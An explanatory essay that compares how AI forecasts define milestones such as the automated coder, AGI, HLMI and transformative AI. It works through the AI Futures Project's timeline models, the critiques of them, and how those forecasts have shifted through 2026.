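# Human-level coding, AGI and transformative AI: how AI forecasts differ by the milestone they name

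## What a capability milestone is and how two definitions can differ

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) usually give a date by which machines will reach a capability milestone, which is either something they cannot yet do or a stated degree of change they will have caused in the world. Forecasters use many milestones, including software that can replace a company's programmers, systems that match experts at nearly all mental work, machines that can do every job, and economic change as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. People often call all of these "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a term with no agreed definition, so two people who give dates for AGI may be predicting different events.

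In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50% chance that an "automated coder" would exist by mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group defines an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. A few weeks later, a panel of experts surveyed about AGI gave a median forecast of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

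Both dates could be right, because neither definition rules out machines taking over coding in 2028 while lawyers and accountants keep an edge over them until 2050. The dates conflict only for someone who also believes that AI will take over the rest of mental work soon after coding, as Kokotajlo does. In January 2026 his median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In April he moved it about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029. He and the panel therefore disagree by some two decades, but this is clear only from their dates for similar events, not from comparing 2028 with 2050.

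### What a forecast consists of

A forecast needs an event that people could recognize when it happens. Forecasters call a checkable definition an operationalization, and the written rules for settling a question its resolution criteria. The Forecasting Research Institute, for instance, defined AGI and asked its panelists how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's forecast of 2050 is therefore, strictly speaking, a forecast of what a group of experts will agree on.

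A forecast also spreads probability over dates, and a single year only summarizes that spread. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over the following decades. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2030, when the running total passes 50%. AI forecasts often have this lopsided shape, since a milestone cannot arrive earlier than today but can always take longer. The panel's AGI forecast is lopsided in the same direction. A quarter of the probability falls before 2039, 11 years before the median, and the three-quarter mark comes in 2065, 15 years after it.

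In January 2026, the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared two different kinds of figure when they reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction. The older figure came from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, in which coding is fully automated in 2027. Lifland explained on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By the time it was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to 2028, and 2027 was the mode. The newspapers compared that mode with a new figure from the group's website, which was the output of a model using Lifland's parameters rather than Kokotajlo's, each set at its median value. Such an output can differ a good deal from the median of the model's simulations. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact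 moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but readers could not have learned the size of that delay from the headlines.

Many forecasts also depend on a condition. The panel's 2050 date assumes that experts will come to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. A forecaster who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and by 2065 at 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, so the chance would reach 50% somewhere between those years. (This calculation is rough because the figures are medians across a panel, not one person's beliefs.) In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and said they now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The forecasters admitted that they had been unclear about this before and that some of them had been assuming the opposite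 of what their supplementary materials implied, so it is unclear what condition their 2028 date from April depends on.

### How definitions differ

Definitions differ most visibly in which tasks they count. The automated coder milestone covers only coding. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about all mainly non-physical occupations, which include accounting but not plumbing. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the milestone in a long-running series of surveys of AI researchers, covers every task, including plumbing. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the definition of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus is too strict in some ways and too lax in others. Because the definition includes robotics, a system good enough for remote office work could fail to meet it. A system that did meet it might still be unable to do most remote jobs, because the criteria leave out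 long projects pursued independently.

Definitions can also differ in which human they compare the AI with. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the median person paid to do the task. The Forecasting Research Institute used a professional at the 90th percentile, although a footnote in its post describes the standard as top human performance. The AI Futures Project compares its "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) with the best human experts, and the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027* had to match the best engineer at a leading AI company.

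A forecast date can depend heavily on whether the milestone covers most tasks or all of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, defines AGI as a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. TED-AI has to manage virtually all cognitive tasks, and HLMI every task. Two forecasters who agree on when machines will overtake people at each task would still give different dates if one forecast "most" and the other "every". The first would give the date when machines overtake people at more than half of the tasks, while the second would give the date for the last task, which could come decades later if even one task proves hard to automate.

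Definitions can also differ on cost and speed. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute allows AI to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent labor. A machine that did an accountant's work at three times an accountant's cost would meet the Institute's cost limit but not HLMI's. The superhuman coder had to be both cheaper and much faster than the human engineer. The automated coder's definition doesn't mention price, but a company deciding whether it would rather lose its engineers or its AI would surely consider cost.

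Most of the well-known definitions don't say how often an AI must succeed at a task. (The Forecasting Research Institute's "90%" is a share of tasks, not a success rate.) Forecasters who do specify a rate mostly use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks, and finds the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A three-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person three hours, however long the AI takes. An AI's horizon is shorter at 80% than at 50%, so the rate has to be given with the figure. On May 8, 2026, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes; less than three weeks earlier, the longest had been 1.5 hours. The researcher Richard Ngo has proposed a similar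 idea. As summarized by AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, a "1-second AGI" can do most tasks that take a human a second, and a "1-month AGI" can do work on the scale of developing a new app. It is harder to decide what horizon a milestone requires. In April Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, and by August his group was unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to that milestone.

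Some definitions require one system to have all the abilities, while others let many specialized systems share the work. In the 2019 survey, machines had to do the tasks "collectively". *My AI Opinions*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, likewise counts AI as smarter than the top human geniuses even if one system outdoes Einstein at physics and another outdoes Mozart at music. Definitions also differ on where the AI must be available. An automated coder could exist inside one company without anyone outside knowing, but the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must be commercially available.

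Lastly, a definition may concern what AI could do or what it is actually doing. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked when "full automation of labor" (FAOL) would come, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". A forecast about unemployment or economic growth concerns adoption instead.

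### From ability to use to effect

Sarma and colleagues divide this last difference into three stages. Capability is reached when the first system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when companies have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labor markets, national security or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists mostly forecast capability and economists mostly forecast societal transformation, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be correct.

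It is unclear how far apart the stages lie. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. The stages can also overlap. Alexander expects AI that outclasses the best human minds to arrive before society has finished absorbing AI of roughly human ability. These differences affect decisions. In war games held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

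The RAND report discloses that large language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting of its text, while human researchers directed, revised and checked it. Some errors in definitions remain. The summary describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although survey respondents were told to disregard deployment. A later chapter gives results from the same survey but describes HLMI in the words of an older survey. These errors do not affect the three stages, which do not depend on any survey, but the survey itself is a safer source for the wording of its questions.

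### Where the terms come from

By 2009, AGI was the name of a research field with its own conference, then in its second year. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) recounts that Baum, Goertzel and colleagues polled the participants there about when AGI might arrive. The term had no fixed definition. When Holden Karnofsky was choosing priorities for the funder Open Philanthropy, he took his definition from Wikipedia, which described AGI as a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can.

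The term HLMI entered forecasting through a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They defined it as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of their 170 respondents, 72 came from an AGI conference and only 29 were leading AI experts, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Grace and colleagues kept the name for their 2016 survey but used a stricter definition. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), HLMI requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2019 survey used the same initials for "human-level machine intelligence", with a threshold of 90% of economically relevant tasks. HLMI has therefore had at least three meanings, and a chart that connects the survey medians may reflect changes in the question as well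 as changes in opinion.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used his own term, "transformative AI" (TAI), for AI that precipitates a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted the term to be broader than AGI, so that it would also cover a system that sped up science enormously but lacked many human abilities. He added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet just by being able to do the work behind most full-time jobs at about the cost of employing people, and he acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers have since used the term more loosely, for changes on the scale of the one electricity brought, which is far smaller than what Karnofsky had in mind.

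Even one person's forecasts can refer to different events at different times. The AI Futures Project has charted Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI back to 2018, but the statements behind the chart concern several milestones: parity between human and machine intelligence, HLMI, a "point of no return" and the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

The table gives the main milestones in their most common current wording. TAI appears in Karnofsky's first, broader sense.

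| Milestone | Tasks | Human comparison | How much of the work | Cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Coding | Engineers at a leading AI company | Enough to outweigh the whole human team | Not stated | The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Coding | Best engineer at a leading AI company | Any coding task | Much cheaper, and much faster | The AI exists |
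| TED-AI | Cognitive | Top experts | Virtually all | Not stated | The AI exists |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Non-physical | 90th-percentile professional | At least 90% of tasks in every such occupation | Up to 5 times human labor | The AI is on sale and most panelists agree it is AGI |
| HLMI (surveys by Grace and colleagues) | All | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than people | Unaided machines can do the work |
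| FAOL | All | Human workers | Every occupation | Cheaper than people | Machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them |
| TAI | Any | None | Not stated | Not stated | AI brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution |

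## The case for forecasting full automation of coding

The AI Futures Project forecasts when coding will be automated because it expects coding to be the first skill whose automation would speed up AI development. AI companies improve their models largely by running experiments. Researchers decide what to try, engineers write the code, and researchers interpret the results. If AIs wrote all the code, a company would get through its experiments faster and have its next models sooner. Those models would probably also be better at the researchers' work, which takes what the group calls research taste. Once AIs match the best researchers at that too, the company no longer needs people to improve its AI. If this is right, a forecast for any later milestone depends on when coding is automated.

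Forecasters who choose this milestone can also put off some hard questions. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo finds it plausible that current AI has two limits: it doesn't keep learning on the job as people do, and it needs far more data than they do to learn something. Anyone forecasting AGI has to guess when researchers will overcome these limits. Kokotajlo thinks a forecaster of coding may not have to, because much larger versions of current systems might automate nearly all of AI research even if neither problem has been solved. He expects the faster research to produce the missing breakthroughs soon afterwards.

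Coding is also easier to measure than general ability. METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, and the AI Futures Project considers them better evidence than older comparisons between computers and the human brain. The group has no comparable evidence for general ability, and it admits that its model converts skill at AI research into skill at everything else only very roughly.

Finally, full automation of coding should give some warning of AGI. Kokotajlo's April medians put TED-AI about a year after the automated coder, so a government that waited for TED-AI would lose that year. This argument depends on how closely the two events are linked. If a shortage of chips for experiments holds research back however fast code is written, automated coding could arrive long before AGI and be of little use in predicting its date.

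### From the superhuman coder to the automated coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written for *AI 2027*, defines a superhuman coder by how much work it could do. A leading AI company has one if it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 copies of the AI for each of its human research engineers, with each copy finishing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers could then run 6,000 copies, which together would do the work of 180,000 engineers as good as its best. The tasks include writing the code for an experiment in any researcher's specialty, but not choosing which experiment to run.

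By December 2025 the AI Futures Project had made the automated coder its headline milestone. The definition about layoffs is informal. For its model, the group imagines putting the AI into a present-day company and removing all the human coders. The AI counts as an automated coder if the company could run it on 5% of its computing budget and progress as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. An automated coder therefore has to match the human team's output, whereas a superhuman coder has to produce at least 900 times as much.

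The group thinks the two milestones are closer together than that factor suggests. AIs are already quick and cheap at the tasks they can do, and their prices fall fast. When Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated time horizons in 2025, they added only four months for the speed and cost requirement. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave late 2030 for the automated coder and December 2031 for the superhuman coder. The first date is the median of many simulations and the second comes from a single run with every input at its median, so the gap of about a year is only a rough guide. The newer milestone, the automated coder, is easier to reach, so comparing the group's April 2025 dates for the superhuman coder with its December dates for the automated coder understates how much the forecast lengthened.

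The layoff definition is hard to apply because no company will ever face the choice it describes. A company with an AI that good can keep its engineers too, and would want to, since people and AI together will get more done than either alone. A forecasting question that used this definition would therefore have to be settled by asking executives what they would do if they had to choose. Their answer might also depend on things other than the AI's ability. Engineers who had spent two years supervising AIs might be badly out of practice at writing code themselves, and the company might then prefer to keep the AI even if it was worse than the engineers used to be.

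The technical version avoids the last problem because it compares the AI with a present-day team working without AI, but it is still a thought experiment. A company could run a small version by giving some projects to AIs alone and similar ones to people alone. Doing this for the hardest projects, which would show whether the milestone had been reached, would be expensive. The milestone is still meaningful, since economists often value a thing by what people would give up to keep it. But these difficulties mean that outsiders are unlikely to agree on the month the automated coder arrived, and that a forecaster needs something else to track in the meantime.

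### Three ways to date the automated coder

The group's model tracks the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in software. If a better training method halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, effective compute doubles. To predict when the automated coder will arrive, the model needs an estimate of the effective compute required to train one. Until August 2026, that estimate was based only on time horizons. The AI Futures Project then added two more methods, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue.

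To use time horizons, a forecaster guesses how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's coders, then extrapolates the trend to that length. The guess is the weakest part, since the group isn't sure that any finite horizon would be enough. In 2025 Lifland thought the superhuman coder would need a 10-year horizon on tasks like METR's, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half.

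The forecast also depends heavily on the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo takes an AI's horizon to be the length of task beyond which a company would do better to hire a person. If AIs will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, by this definition their horizon must become infinite, which cannot happen through steady doubling. He therefore prefers a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In December 2025, switching to steady doubling with his other settings unchanged delayed the model's date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. He also doubted some of the measurements. METR seemed to have timed more skilled people on the longer tasks, and because of the way it fits its curves, an AI that improves at some tasks can end up with a shorter measured horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by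 OpenAI and Google to argue that AIs manage far shorter tasks in real work than METR's results suggest, and that the gap is growing.

Kokotajlo wrote in December that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed. By August the group gave uplift more weight than the other two methods, although the data were still poor. The forecasters disagree much less about how far an automated coder would speed up a company's coding than about what horizon it would need, and the date depends less on whether the trend is superexponential. But nobody has measured uplift well. Horizons come from a published test, whereas the growth rate of uplift comes largely from asking Anthropic's employees how much faster AI makes them, which the group thinks they probably overestimate.

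The third method starts from the annualized revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index has risen by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, and assume that revenue is now growing five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much the leading company would be earning when it had just built an automated coder.

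Revenue is easy to observe but only loosely connected with coding. A company can earn more by devoting more of its chips to serving customers, or by raising its margins, without its AI getting better. The forecasters tried to account for this intuitively when they chose their inputs. They also admit that revenue may not keep growing exponentially with ability, even if everything else stays the same.

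All three methods gave similar dates. This struck Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs before calculating the results, and made him somewhat more confident. But the methods are less independent than they look, because the same few people chose the inputs and all three methods rely on the same projected growth in effective compute. If that growth slows, all three dates will be too early. The AI Futures Project also mentions that its members may have unconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their views, and that Lifland saw results from a simple version of the uplift model before he chose his inputs.

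### Working through the uplift method

The simple version of the uplift method takes only three inputs, and readers can check it by hand. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An engineer who gets no help from AI has an uplift of 1x, so subtracting 1 leaves the part of the speed that comes from AI.

Kokotajlo's median estimate of present uplift in August 2026 was 2x, and he put the automated coder milestone at 20x. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At his median of five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

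The milestone lies as high as 20x, even though an automated coder only has to equal a human team working without AI. This is probably because a company near the milestone would still have both engineers and AIs. Its AIs would do most coding tasks far faster than people, and the engineers could concentrate on the few tasks where the AIs were weakest. By the time the AIs could match a human team without the engineers' help, engineers and AIs together would be many times faster than people alone.

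The table shows what happens when one input changes and the other two stay at Kokotajlo's medians. The dates count from mid-August 2026.

| What changes | Doublings needed | Wait in months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Milestone at 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.5x | 5.25 | 26 | October 2028 |
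| Present uplift of 4x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04x | 8.89 | 44 | April 2030 |

Errors of ordinary size matter most in the doubling time, because the wait is directly proportional to it. If the doubling time is 30% shorter, so is the wait. The other inputs affect only the number of doublings, so errors in them mostly change the wait by less. For example, the milestone is 32x in the median case of the group's full model. Using that figure instead of 20x raises the milestone by more than half but adds less than four months to the wait.

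Present uplift is the exception when it is close to 1x. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the bottom of the range that METR found in a study of programmers, as roughly the lowest believable figure. Starting from 1.04x, uplift minus 1 is 0.04 and has to grow 475-fold, which takes 44 months. The wait is 13 months if the company's engineers already have an uplift of 4x, the average that Anthropic's employees reported in April 2026. Someone who believed the 1.04x figure would also have good reason to distrust the surveys behind the doubling time, and might well expect a later date than the table gives.

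Those surveys deserve some caution anyway. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus 1 went from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the first figure was the median among employees chosen for being heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second was a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from the change of method. The AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the model behind the second survey was unusually capable for its date. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift was growing more slowly. The forecasters have therefore twice used their judgment to adjust the survey result that most affects the forecast date.

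Unlike this calculation, the full model allows for faster or slower growth in computing power and for AI's contribution to AI research. Its uplift curve is close to the simple exponential far from the automated coder milestone, but its doubling time shrinks as the milestone approaches.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The group's first published model, the one behind *AI 2027*, used two methods to forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. One extended METR's time horizons. The other estimated when AIs would do about as well as the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with numerical scores. It then added time for the differences between the benchmark and a real job, such as handling huge codebases or working without ready-made tests. For example, Lifland's median estimate of the time needed for AIs to manage without outside feedback was six months of progress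 at the 2024 pace.

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, published a long critique of both methods. A central complaint was that the superexponential trend had too little justification for how much it influenced the result. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a median doubling time of 4.5 months, and in the superexponential case each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The influence is large because even an endless series of such doublings (4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on) takes only 45 months in total, so the trend reaches every horizon, however long, by the end of 2028.

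On a superexponential trend, the horizon that a superhuman coder needs hardly affects the date. If a working year is 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's requirement of a month and a half of work is about 10 doublings from 15 minutes, and Lifland's requirement of 10 years is about 16. With steady doubling, the trend reaches the two requirements 28 months apart. On the superexponential trend the gap is less than eight months, although Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long. Lifland gave the superexponential case a probability of 45%, so in nearly half of his simulations the date depended largely on an assumption about the curve when it should have depended on evidence about the requirement.

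Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that titotal had found some mistakes and poor communication, promised to fix most of them, and paid a $500 bounty. He disagreed that the model's conclusions were invalid or that it had been unreasonable to publish it in that state. He thought the critique did not refute the main claim, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

That claim is weaker than the model's headline results, so it needs less support. Someone could reject the whole model and still think 2027 is a serious possibility, based on a few years of watching AI progress. The critique now looks like a better judgment of the model than the reply, because the group rebuilt the model six months later and the date moved by years. The dispute about superexponential growth also applies to the new model, since Kokotajlo kept that trend in it. The uplift method helps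 settle the dispute by making the date depend less on whether growth is superexponential.

### How the medians have moved

The table gives each forecaster's own median, after any adjustment to the model's output.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A rebuilt model |
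| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods and new data |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

Even in April 2025, the forecasters' own dates differed from their model's. Lifland's two methods gave 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he set his own median at 2030 to allow for factors the methods left out. In May he revised both methods in response to feedback, and their medians moved to 2029 and 2030. AI had hardly changed in a month, so nearly all of that two-year shift came from the revisions.

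The same is true of the larger shift in December. The AI Futures Project ran the old and new models on the same milestone, the superhuman coder, with Lifland's inputs at their medians. The old horizon model gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with steady doubling. The new one gave December 2031, three to five years later.

The group attributed about two years of the five-year version of the gap to assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The old model had assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. The model also had a bug that overstated AI's speedup in the years before full automation. In an example that Lifland and Jurkovic give, AI speeds up progress 1.1 times today and 8.5 times once the superhuman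 coder exists. Halfway there, the speedup should have been 1.87 times, but the code produced 3.06. In the RE-Bench method, the bug alone had made the median about nine months earlier.

Another year came from allowing for the computing power that experiments need, and another from expecting slower growth in companies' computing power and staff. The last year came from revised inputs, mostly about time horizons. The clearest effect of new evidence was that 0.6 of the five years were added because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings implied. The forecast lengthened mainly because the forecasters corrected their reasoning, so it would be wrong to cite the change as a sign that AI had slowed down.

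In April 2026 the forecasts moved back to earlier dates, this time because of evidence. METR had revised its measurements and tested new models, whose time horizons had kept growing at the fast rate seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removed about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate. Lifland's forecast moved to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gives his previous date as early 2032, though its December post had mid-2032. With either starting date, one winter's evidence reversed most of the delay that the new forecasting model had added to his forecast.

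The August update changed the methods considerably but barely moved the dates. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. The group also compared *AI 2027* with actual events and judged that the world was moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. Uplift was further behind the scenario than the other measures were, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

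Three months later that assessment had reversed. On November 5, METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI progress at the company, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at less than 4%. Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times also takes more than making staff work 1.7 times as fast, because faster workers still have to wait for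 experiments to run.

The November update focuses on the superhuman AI researcher, which can choose experiments as well as code them. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. Under the group's December 2025 definitions, a superhuman AI researcher must qualify as an automated coder, so these forecasts imply that coding will be fully automated in 2027 or sooner.

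The forecast date depends heavily on the method. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations from their existing model that matched the 1.7x speedup, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. A straight-line extension of recent gains in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the speedup that Anthropic's employees report, which is the closest thing to August's uplift method, gave mid-2028. The February date is the least secure because it comes from the few simulations that fitted an observation that was very unlikely under the model, and the model may have a flaw that all its simulations share. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

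Outsiders also have little means of checking the report that prompted the change. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but now thinks that extra computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration, in which case AI accounts for less of it. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks much of the sudden alarm is overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.

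Tadepalli accepts the report as evidence about the automation of AI research. His main objection is that it is not evidence about superintelligence, which may depend on data from fields where AI research offers no help. This counts against the group's forecast of a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, but much less against a forecast about coding.

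## The case for forecasting general cognitive ability

Tadepalli's objection that AI may still lack the data it needs in fields outside AI research is close to the main reason for forecasting general ability instead of coding. Most jobs combine very different tasks. An accountant has to remember what a client decided in March, learn a new tax rule, notice when a figure looks wrong and know when to ask a colleague. An AI that did most of this very well but couldn't remember the client from one day to the next could help an accountant but couldn't replace one.

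*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares an artificial mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) list ten mental faculties, including memory, learning and social cognition. They similarly expect an AI with a significant weakness in any of them to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

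The last few abilities AI gains could matter a great deal. Suppose AI did 90% of the work in every job instantly and for free, while people still did the other 10%. Each worker could then produce ten times as much, but total output would still depend on the number of workers. If AI could also do the last 10%, output could grow with the number of chips instead.

But a tenfold gain would be enormous, so the calculation shows only that AI needs broad abilities to do without people. It can have large effects before it has them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, such as one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can attack power grids. And if the AI Futures Project is right about coding, an AI that is good only at AI research could help build AGI.

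### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To test whether AI meets this definition, someone would have to list the tasks in an economy, weight them by importance, and compare AI with human workers on each. The result could depend on the weights. If AI outperformed people only in jobs that made up 40% of working hours but earned 55% of all wages, it would meet the definition when work is weighted by wages but not when it is weighted by hours.

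The charter also doesn't specify which humans the AI has to outperform or whether physical work counts. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, infer that OpenAI probably didn't mean to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear economic value, and that a definition based on economic value seems to require companies to deploy the AI, which laws or ethical concerns might prevent. The second objection is easier to answer, since an AI could outperform people at a job in a trial without a company deploying it.

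OpenAI hasn't kept to one wording either. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered a third definition, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reject it because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did.

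The charter's definition still matters because OpenAI attached a promise to it. OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The charter gives a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which means that the median forecast for the other project's AGI is less than two years away. Two people who read "most economically valuable work" differently could disagree by years about when that trigger is met.

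### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term AGI as a book title in 2001, unaware that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 paper on military technology. Legg meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, point out that this definition leaves open which tasks and which people. They replace the single threshold with a grid that rates an AI's performance separately from its generality.

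| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
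| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A general system is rated by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so it can perform far above that level on some of them. Morris and colleagues revised the paper in 2025, but its ratings date from September 2023 and are a poor guide to current models.

The grid rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist, as no more general than a chess program. It also lets forecasters choose a level. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" fits most earlier definitions and may bring rapid social change once reached. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter at the Exceptional level, two steps higher. That seems too high if the charter's phrase "outperform humans" means doing better than the typical worker, since an AI at the 51st percentile would do that.

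Morris and colleagues offer no test, and leave open which tasks count, what share of them an AI must pass, and whether some are compulsory. They particularly want to include metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, because developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance. They refer to "most" tasks in the grid, but when they discuss testing, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably short of 100%.

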